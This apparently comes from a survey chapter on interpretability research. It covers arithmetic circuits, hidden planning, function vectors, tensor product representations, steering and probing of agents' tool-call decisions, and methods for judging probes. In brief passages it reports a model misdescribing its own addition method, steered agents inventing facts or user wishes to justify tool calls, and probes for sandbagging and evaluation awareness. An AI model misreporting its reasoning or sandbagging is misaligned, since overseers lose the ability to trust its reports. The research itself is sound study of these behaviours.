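*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this literature into algorithmic and heuristic camps. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. For example, a hypothetical neuron whose input is $\cos(2\pi(n-5)/10)$, where $n$ is the sum, and which is active only when that input is positive, would respond to sums ending in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the ten-hour clock. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits either description.

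Researchers still disagree about how much of the computation a single formula can cover. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The rest could come from irregular rules like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, or the formula may need more terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

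*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same Llama model, gives the best evidence so far that addition is a reusable operator. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It doesn't rotate from August to February, even though it represents the months in a circle, so finding a geometric structure in the activations doesn't show that the computation uses it. The circle is visible at the word "August", but at the final token it becomes reliably visible only from about layer 22, after the model has done the addition in layer 18.

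Swapping activations between tasks gave the predicted results in both directions. Patching activations from "6+8=" into questions about other months made the model answer "February". Patching activations from the August question into an unrelated sum made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". Across these patches into sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never raised the probability of a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September.

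The researchers had trained the patched directions to produce such effects, so the result could be a subspace patching illusion. Two findings reduce that worry. Directions fitted only on ordinary sums could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. They also traced the addition in all four tasks to the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. So at least in this model, a small set of neurons with simple individual patterns together carry out a general procedure.

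### Two-step recall

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can find Texas and then its capital, or it can use a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing Texas with California in the middle step changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that this step matters but doesn't rule out that the direct association is also active.

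Their other interventions changed the argument and the operation separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features mostly intact. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, the answer was no longer a capital. It would be hard to explain why these parts can change independently if the model had only memorised the whole phrase.

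The operator was less general than the Sacramento result suggests. When the researchers inserted features for something other than a US state, they sometimes had to insert them more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

When a model gets a two-step question wrong, an analyst can check whether the middle result is present inside the model. If it is missing, the first step failed. If it is present, the problem lies in the second step or in a shortcut that overrode it. Feucht and colleagues ran this check on month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the middle result is the sum 30. They read the sum by patching it into an addition prompt. The correct sum came out in 63% of the patches, so in those cases the model had done the addition but failed to turn the number into a month.

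### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their networks also take intermediate steps that don't appear in the text while producing a single token. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this routinely. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with "27", the features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but they also feed a later step that multiplies by 3. Other features that respond to the form of the expression help determine which effect is stronger.

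A model's unwritten steps can also include planning later words. When asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Steering those features changed the second line's final word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

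A model's description of its own method can be wrong. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and answered "95", the researchers asked how it had done so. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the trace for that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit paths as before. Training teaches a model both to add and to produce explanations like those people write, but nothing forces its explanations to match how it adds.

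### Signals that select an operation

A prompt can specify an operation without naming it. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model answers "slow", so its activations must represent the task of giving opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this representation.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averaged each attention head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task. It then patched these averages, one head at a time, into prompts whose examples had been shuffled so that inputs and outputs no longer matched. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, did the most to restore the right answers. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream made the model perform the task on a new word with no examples, often even in ordinary sentences unlike the original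 prompts.

The function vector resembles the address of an operation in a call. It selects what the model does with the new word, which is the argument. This meets the test of a predictable swap, since an "opposite" vector and a "translate into French" vector should give different answers for the same word. But it doesn't explain how the model carries out the operation. The later layers still have to find the opposite of "fast", and they may do so by looking up a stored pair.

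An analyst should also use the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" to check that a "capital of" vector doesn't simply raise the logits of every capital city.

### Replacing activations with an equation

The experiments so far locate particular inputs and operators. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ask whether a simple equation can describe the whole representation of a structured input. The equation has to preserve order, because if a network only added a vector for 4 to a vector for 7, "4 − 7" and "7 − 4" would have the same representation.

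A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, solves this by pairing every element, or filler, with a role that gives its position. With $f_i$ as the filler's vector and $r_i$ as the role's, the representation is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. Suppose that 4 is $(1,2)$, 7 is $(3,1)$, the left position is $(1,0)$ and the right position is $(0,1)$. Then

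$$\text{"4 − 7"} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{"7 − 4"} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas plain addition gives $(4,3)$ for both. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ then stretch and shift the table to match the network's own activations.

The method, called DISCOVER, has three steps. The researcher first chooses which roles to look for, such as "first" and "second". Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, the researcher replaces those activations with the equation's output and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

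McCoy and colleagues tested ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters. These networks are an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Accuracy stayed at 99.98% or higher with roles that count positions from both ends, but roles that count only from the left did poorly, so the method can fail. The researchers then tested seven language models by approximating the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence, and the equation worked well in all of them. However, a separately trained decoder read the vectors in that test, so the result doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

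A stricter test replaced the input's vectors in all 25 analysed layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, leaving only the fixed instructions unchanged. The model then had to solve six kinds of problem in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best set of roles, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

They could also edit single terms. Given "−2 + 3 * −4", they subtracted the term for 3 in its position and added the one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing the vectors at a filler's own token was usually enough to change it. Moving an element to a different role required editing many tokens, so information about structure seems to be spread more widely.

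A network could also store "3 as the second number" as an indivisible unit, without combining a filler and a role. To test this, they withheld some pairs while fitting the equation and then tested the method on those pairs. If the pairs were indivisible, the method could only guess where the unfamiliar elements belong. With three elements, it would guess correctly one time in six. It did much better than this on almost every task, with the exception of arithmetic in GPT-OSS. The evidence that this model combines numbers and positions systematically is therefore weaker than the successful edits suggest.

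A close approximation shows that the equation captures the information the network needs, but not that the network has all the information in the equation. For example, an equation with positions counted from both ends could perfectly fit a network that tracks positions only from the left. McCoy and colleagues also point out that several other schemes for combining fillers and roles are special cases of their equation, so a good fit can't show which scheme the network uses.

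The separate decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences correctly from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the equation's version of them. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network implements a symbolic structure with some noise. But the equation leaves out whatever made the network's vectors harder to decode, and that part may matter for explaining errors.

The best roles came from a parser that the researchers wrote for each task. In the coding task, one role was "second letter in the list that is the value of x". The parser must find the list that belongs to x before it can assign this role, so the result can't explain how a network dereferences x. The arithmetic result is similarly limited because the equation adds a separate term for each number and symbol, and such a sum can't represent the product of two numbers. The sum can represent 3 and −4 in their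 proper places, but the rest of the network still has to multiply them.

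## Reading and changing an agent's decision to call a tool

A language model that can't reliably multiply two large numbers can call a calculator instead. Developers call a model an "agent" when it works through tasks using outside tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent for 235 × 48, and the agent's prompt describes a calculator and a web search. Whether the model needs a tool, whether it will call one, and which one it will call are separate questions. It might call the calculator for a product it could work out alone, or answer a much harder one without a tool and get it wrong. An analyst who finds a signal for one of these can't assume it tracks the others.

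### Whether the task needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that a model needs a tool. They wrote tasks in arithmetic, factual recall and step-by-step procedures, at three levels of difficulty. The easy tasks include 235 × 48, the capital of France and the output of a one-line program. The hard ones include products of numbers in the trillions, questions about invented events, and programs that run for 20 rounds.

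To label each task, the researchers had the model answer it without tools and marked the task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool above a random task that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

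Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need tools, but the label measures only whether a model failed the task without one. A model can fail because it misread the question, which a calculator wouldn't fix, or succeed by a lucky guess. Failure and need nearly coincide in this benchmark because the researchers designed the hard tasks around the tools, but they could differ in ordinary use.

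The probe may also rely on features visible in the task text, such as the number of digits or an unfamiliar name. Its AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.91 among medium tasks alone, so it does more than separate the easy level from the hard one. But the training and test tasks came from the same 15 environments, each with its own wording and probably its own failure rate, so the wording alone may help predict failure. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the task text would show how much the activations add.

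What the probe detects has little influence on how often the models call tools by default. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Telling a model that tools are expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Qwen3-4B lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

### Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning

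Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that reasoning leads to the tool call in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Its probe predicts what the model goes on to do, whether or not the task needs a tool.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks before the first word of reasoning. It fell when the models were about 5% of the way through their reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

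These numbers don't establish that the model had decided before it started writing. Some of the prompts offer no tools, or only tools that don't fit the request, so a person could often predict the outcome from the prompt alone. An early probe would also score well if the model decided only while writing but based its decision mostly on the prompt. When the early and late predictions disagree, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

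The researchers also built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation before no-call outcomes from the average before calls. At the greatest strength they tested, the vector reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted it. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. This is good evidence that the steering vector influences the decision, but weaker evidence about timing. They applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have affected the reasoning as well as the call itself. Patching only the last position of the prompt, and no later tokens, would be a cleaner test.

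When steering produced a new tool call, the model's written reasoning justified the call and gave no sign that the vector had caused it. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with the vector added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had produced a new call. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

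### One verb that switches the call on or off

An agent's prompt can contain hundreds of tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and formatting rules, so it is hard to find two prompts that differ only in whether the model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that changing one verb can change whether the model calls a tool. When the prompt offers a tool for writing files, Qwen3-8B calls it if the user asks it to "write" a function, but answers in prose if the user asks it to "discuss" the same function.

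Every tool call starts with a special marker, so the model's first output token shows whether it has decided to call a tool. The researchers collected 500 pairs of coding prompts. One prompt in each pair uses an execution verb such as "write", "build" or "save", and the other uses an analysis verb such as "discuss", "explore" or "review". They kept only pairs in which swapping the verb changed the decision, so the pairs don't show how often such a swap changes the decision in general.

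They patched activations from the execution prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. In early layers, patching worked at the verb. Later, it worked at the last position of the prompt, and at layer 24 it produced a call in all 200 held-out pairs. They then averaged the difference between the two activations at that point over the other 300 pairs. This average is the tool-call vector, and they added it to the analysis prompts and subtracted it from the execution prompts:

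| Prompts | Change at layer 24 | Logit of the call marker | Share of prompts with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis verb | Add the vector | 25.11 → 32.50 | 0% → 100% |
| Execution verb | Subtract the vector | 32.28 → 24.80 | 100% → 0% |

To judge the size of these effects, Gong and colleagues divided each by the gap that the verb itself creates, which is $32.28 - 25.11 = 7.17$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{7.17} = \frac{7.39}{7.17} \approx 1.03, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{7.17} = \frac{7.48}{7.17} \approx 1.04$$

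A value of 1 means the vector moves the logit as far as changing the verb does. Both values are slightly above 1, so the vector overshoots a little.

Calling the second number "necessity" overstates the result. Subtracting the vector moves the activation to where an analysis verb would have put it, rather than only removing a signal, and a large enough shift could prevent a call even if the model normally decided by another route.

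A further experiment gives better evidence that the decision passes through this direction. The researchers swapped the outputs of MLP layers 20 to 23 between paired prompts, which raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 95%. When they then restored only the activation's original coordinate along this direction at layer 24, the call rate fell to 0%. When they restored everything except that coordinate, the rate was 99.5%.

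A probe could distinguish execution prompts from analysis prompts at layer 1, but the difference along the tool-call vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and rose sharply only between layers 20 and 23. The early signal reflects which kind of verb the user chose, and the network has not yet turned this into a decision at that point.

### Where the pull towards calling comes from

One might expect "write" to create an urge to call and "discuss" to leave the model as it was. Gong and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" for comparison:

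| Parts of the prompt before the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and tool description | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which shows how to write a call, makes a call nearly certain on its own, even if the user only wants a discussion. Adding the tool description makes the model's decision depend on the request. The template's effect also depends on whether there is a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls even with the full prompt.

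Analysis verbs then suppress this tendency. The researchers used transcoders to split the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into features. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on execution prompts. One of them, in layer 23, responded most strongly to "discuss" and "explore", and its output vector pointed towards words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

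Switching off the five strongest suppressing features, out of more than 650,000 in those layers, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. But switching off the top five closed only about 9% of the gap along the vector, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

Whether a verb counts as "execution" or "analysis" also depends on the tool. With the file-writing tool, "review" led to a call in 4% of prompts and "write" in 100%. When the researchers offered a tool for submitting reviews instead, "review" rose to 100% and "write" fell to 34%. The network must therefore combine the verb with the tool description before it computes the decision.

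Gong and colleagues say the main thing they can't explain is how the model turns a request and a list of tools into a position along the vector. They know which layers form the vector and some of the features involved. Their searches for a small circuit found relevant components, but reproducing the behaviour closely required many more, spread across the network. They know more about the later steps. Some later attention heads attend more strongly to the format template when the model is about to make a call, and one feature in layer 34 responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions and promotes the call marker. Setting that feature to its execution-prompt value was enough to produce a call on 37% of analysis prompts.

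### The same vector in longer conversations

The researchers derived the vector from short coding prompts with one tool, so they also tested it on other kinds of prompts. With its length rescaled for each domain, it switched calls on and off in every test prompt for web search, database queries and email. It also stopped 93% of the calls that Qwen3-8B made in response to requests that contained no instruction, such as a remark that the user hasn't got round to something yet.

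The effect was weaker in multi-turn conversations with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools, taken from a telecom support benchmark. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made. Adding it made the model call a tool at 70% of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

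Adding the vector raised the call marker's logit by 19.4 on average in these conversations, more than twice the rise in the coding prompts, yet it reversed fewer decisions. The marker's logit must exceed that of every other possible first token, so its value alone doesn't determine the decision. Reporting only the rise in that logit would wrongly suggest that the vector works better in long conversations.

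In six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, subtracting each model's own vector stopped between 61% and 97% of calls, so the weak result for removal is specific to Qwen3-8B. Adding the vectors produced calls in 7.5% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. In all seven models, suppression on analysis prompts contributed more than promotion on execution prompts.

### Which tool the model names

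Once a model has started a call, it has to write the name of a tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which name the model writes by editing its activations. For each of 15 tools, they took two requests that call for it and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. To switch from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added 0.7 times the difference at the last layer, on a request they hadn't used for the averages. The 15 tools give $15 \times 14 = 210$ ordered pairs to test.

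With steering, eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target's full name in 56% to 78% of the 210 pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, each model named the target in at most 3 pairs. These rates are less precise than they would be with 210 independent pairs, because the pairs reuse the same 15 requests and 15 targets. Allowing for this, the 56% rate for Gemma 3 4B could be anywhere from 35% to 77%.

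Most of the failures occurred because four of the fifteen tools, `get_weather`, `get_stock_price`, `get_news` and `get_directions`, have names that start with the same token. Steering often produced "get" and then the wrong ending. The models reached these four targets in only 11% to 20% of attempts, compared with 71% to 99% for the other eleven. The four account for 56 of the 210 pairs, so even a model at the top of both ranges would have an overall success rate of only $(0.20 \times 56 + 0.99 \times 154)/210 \approx 78\%$.

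The conference page for *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* still has an earlier abstract, which reports switching success rates of 77% to 100%. That range matches a smaller run with the same eight models and 30 pairs. The smaller run counted a switch as successful if the first five characters of the target's name appeared in the output, and it seems to have used names such as `weather` that start differently from one another. The abstract also gives 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters, but that range leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 77%.

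In the later experiments, measured accuracy depended on both the scoring and the tool names. On the 210 pairs, accuracy was 81% to 100% when only the first token counted and 56% to 78% when the full name had to be right. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools to start differently, full-name accuracy rose to between 77% and 90% in the three models they retested, although the intervention had hardly changed. The first-token range describes how often steering starts the right name when the names are easy to tell apart. The lower, full-name range is more relevant to a user who needs the right tool to run.

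The gap between first-token and full-name scores widens with longer tool lists. In a separate test with one example request per tool, three models produced the full target name in 63% to 75% of pairs with 15 tools, but in 20% to 25% with 150. The first token matched the target in at least 90% of pairs at both lengths. The gap probably widens because longer lists contain more names that begin the same way.

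### A tool or only its name

A vector that makes the model write "translate" might represent the tool, or it might simply raise the score of the word. The output vocabulary matrix provides a direct comparison, because its row for the first token of a tool's name is the direction that raises that token's logit. Wu and colleagues removed from each steering vector everything that lay along these directions for any tool on the list, and kept its length about the same. The table gives the share of 30 pairs in which the first token switched:

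| Model | Middle layer, full vector | Middle layer, name directions removed | Last layer, full vector | Last layer, name directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 87% | 97% | 0% |

At the last layer, the steering vector works only by raising the score of the tool's name. A direction built from the output matrix alone works better there, producing the full name in 78% of pairs in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 67% for the steering vector. But at layer 23 of the same model, about two thirds of the way through, the steering vector produced the full name in 46% of pairs and the output direction in 0%. The middle layers therefore hold something that later layers turn into a name.

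Renaming the tools gives a hint of what the vectors carry. The researchers replaced every name with a synonym and reused the old vectors at a middle layer. Gemma 3 4B wrote the target's new name in 44 of 210 pairs, compared with 2 for a random direction. The counts were 27 and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 and 1 in Qwen 3 4B. Vectors rebuilt with the new names succeeded in 60 to 132 pairs. Some of the old vectors' effect survives renaming, but most of it is lost.

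### What the request gives away

The same averages can also predict a tool without steering. The analyst compares the activation for a new request with each tool's average and picks the closest. On a benchmark of function-calling requests, this method identified the right tool for 75% of requests using activations from the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The model itself wrote the right tool name for 3%. The earlier abstract suggests that base models represent the right tool before they can write its name.

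The latest version adds a control that weakens this reading. Wu and colleagues gave the requests to a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector representing its meaning, without the tool list or the language model's activations. They classified the encoder's vectors in much the same way and identified the right tool for 81% of requests, compared with 61% to 82% using the four base models' activations. Activations that reflect what the user asked for would produce these results whether or not the model had chosen a tool.

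A better test asks whether the activations can predict the model's mistakes. If the user wants a hotel and the model is about to book a flight, the request points to the hotel tool, while a signal of the model's own choice should point to the flight. The researchers tried this on MetaTool, a benchmark in which each request comes with ten similar tools, and checked what share of each model's wrong calls each method predicted:

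| Model | Wrong calls | Its own activations | Sentence encoder | Closest tool description | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 274 | 57% | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 227 | 46% | 30% | 43% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 22% | 24% | 37% | 44% or 34% |

Gemma's activations clearly contain information specific to Gemma. Llama's activations do better than the encoder, but hardly better than picking the tool whose description is closest to the request. Qwen's activations predict Qwen's mistakes less well than Gemma's or Llama's activations do, at least at the last layer.

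A test that shuffled the list of tools supports the result for Gemma. Some requests led to different calls under two orders of the same ten tools, so the request alone couldn't explain the change. In these cases, Gemma's activations matched the call made under the same order 172 times and the call made under the other order 75 times. For Qwen, the counts were 76 and 76. Wu and colleagues still don't claim to have found a decision in Gemma. The activations could represent how the model interprets the request and the list before it chooses a tool.

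### Warnings and repairs

An operator wants to catch a wrong call before the software carries it out. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Healy and colleagues that detects invented or mistaken tool calls from a model's activations. Wu and colleagues' own warning signal is the gap between the two closest tool averages. A small gap suggests that the model does not clearly favor either tool. In an early version of their study, Gemma 3 27B made errors on 17% of the quarter of requests with the smallest gaps and on 1% of the quarter with the largest.

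If each quarter contained 125 of the 500 requests, the reported ratio of 21 times as many errors means about 21 errors against one, and a second error in the safer group would have halved it. The pattern was also weaker in smaller models and in Llama. A small gap may only mean that a request fits two tools, which a sentence encoder could also detect. The gap can still be a useful warning, but it needs to be compared with the encoder before it is treated as evidence that the model is hesitating.

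Changing a wrong call is harder to justify than flagging one. On MetaTool, Wu and colleagues took requests that three models had answered wrongly and steered the models towards the right tool. The models then named it in 44% to 50% of cases. Steering towards a randomly chosen third tool, also wrong, succeeded in 57% to 63%. This may be because models tend to confuse tools with similar vectors, and those are the hardest to switch between. The intervention moves the model towards whichever tool the experimenter picks, so using it as a correction requires already knowing the right tool.

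The call also needs suitable arguments. Steering from a weather tool to a search tool changes the argument from a location, "Tokyo", to a query, "weather in Tokyo". This change seems to come mostly from the new tool's name, because writing that name into the reply without steering had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 3 4B, both methods produced arguments of the right form in 70% of pairs. When the researchers replaced parameter names such as "location" with labels such as "p1", the figure for the written name fell to 10%, although the prompt listed the new labels. In Qwen 3 4B, it fell from 27% to 0%. These models seem to rely more on familiar names than on the description they are given, so a steered call can have the right tool name and still be useless. Some steered calls also contain invented values, such as a stock ticker when the original request was to set an alarm.

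A repair should therefore improve the outcome of the task without access to the correct answers and without breaking calls that were already right. The evidence that steering does this is poor. In the early version of the study, Wu and colleagues steered five models on 20 multi-turn airline tasks each. Changes in success rate ranged from −30 to +10 percentage points, with no consistent direction and an uncertainty of about 22 points on each result.

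Sun and colleagues tested an intervention that comes closer, though it addresses unnecessary calls, not wrong ones. A probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, and the system starts the model's reply with a sentence stating that prediction. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. On a separate search benchmark, it cut calls by up to 56% without loss of accuracy. The prediction reaches the model only through that sentence, so the method can work even if the activations the probe reads play no part in the model's own decision to call a tool.

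## Judging what a probe has shown

Sun and colleagues wanted to cut unnecessary tool calls, so their probe only had to predict when a task needs a tool. Researchers often draw a stronger conclusion when a probe predicts a property from a network's activations, namely that the network must represent and use that property.

Suppose a probe predicts, from a model's activations, that 235 × 48 needs a calculator. The stronger conclusion could be wrong in at least four ways:

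- The prompt gives the property away, for example through the number of digits.
- The probe does the computing. It estimates the difficulty from information about the digits, which the network itself never does.
- The probe detects something that merely goes along with hard problems in the data, such as the wording of a template.
- The network does represent difficulty, but no later layer uses it.

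### Information already in the prompt

Until a model writes its first word, its activations depend only on the prompt, so anything a probe finds in them could in principle be recovered from the text. How much a high probe score shows about the network depends on how hard that recovery is. If counting words is enough, the score is weak evidence.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. It fits two baselines on the probe's labels, one that always guesses the most common class and one that sees only the words of the prompt. The probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both, and its contribution is

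$$\text{added accuracy} = \text{best probe accuracy} - \text{best baseline accuracy}$$

If a probe scores 91%, the word classifier 86% and the constant guess 60%, the probe adds 5 points over the word classifier, although it beats the constant guess by 31. The probe's layer should be chosen on data outside the test set, since picking the best of 40 layers by test score inflates the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer within the training data.

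Whether a probe beats a classifier based on word counts depends on the property being detected. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the word-count classifier detected jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.981, against 0.932 for the probe. The probe did better on sentiment, with 0.966 against 0.834, because word counts don't capture that "not bad" is praise. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which the researchers had transferred from another model without new labels. Wu and colleagues checked their tool-choice results against a sentence encoder, which is a stronger baseline of the same kind.

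When a probe is applied after a model has written some reasoning, the baseline should be given that text too. *Why2Speak* found that probes for a model's decision to act or abstain barely beat a prompt classifier before the reasoning and clearly beat it afterwards. This is consistent with the model deciding as it reasons, but the later activations also reflect the written reasoning, which the prompt classifier isn't given. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* shows how much probes can depend on such text. Probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had an AUROC of 0.89 on unfiltered text, but only 0.51, about the same as guessing, on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it.

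### Whether the probe does the computing

A large enough probe can learn a task from almost any input that preserves the relevant information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. They define

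$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is the least informative. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that word identity is easier to read from it.

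Later work disputed what the random labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task rewards memorising. The task gives "love" the same tag every time, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomised model. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, the source of the activations wouldn't matter.

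The control also needs items that appear in both training and test data. If a probe for the countries of landmarks is tested only on new landmarks, memorising random labels can't help, and control accuracy will be at chance whatever the probe's size. A probe that picks up a correlated property can also be highly selective, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

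### Correlated properties

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own vocabulary and layout, so the probe could have reached that accuracy by identifying the benchmark.

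To tell the two apart, they used regression to remove from the activations anything predictable from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

The test can't support that conclusion. Benchmark and reasoning type are the same label, so removing one removes the other, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model had represented reasoning perfectly. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the removal may have taken out genuine signal. They left the more informative test, which would remove only option count and response length, for later work.

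The steering experiment is also weak evidence. Moving activations from one type towards another corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Of the 20 random directions, 5 did at least as well, which gives $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. With at most 15 questions, the difference is about one answer, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The study does show that its 100% accuracy is no evidence for separate modes of reasoning, but this is a narrower claim than the one in its title.

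A better design varies the property and its correlates separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. It used a 2×2 set of prompts and rewritten versions to partly separate whether a prompt was an evaluation from whether it was formatted like a benchmark question. The probes mostly responded to the format and failed on free-form prompts.

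### New combinations of known factors

A probe can also fail when the test data combine familiar factors in new ways. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

In an invented example, three concepts share two dimensions, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. A probe has to detect concept 1, and its training data contain only two combinations:

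| Active concepts | Activation | Is concept 1 present? | Is the first number positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | $(1,1)$ | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 (training) | $(-2,0)$ | No | No |
| 1 and 3 (new) | $(-1,-1)$ | Yes | No |
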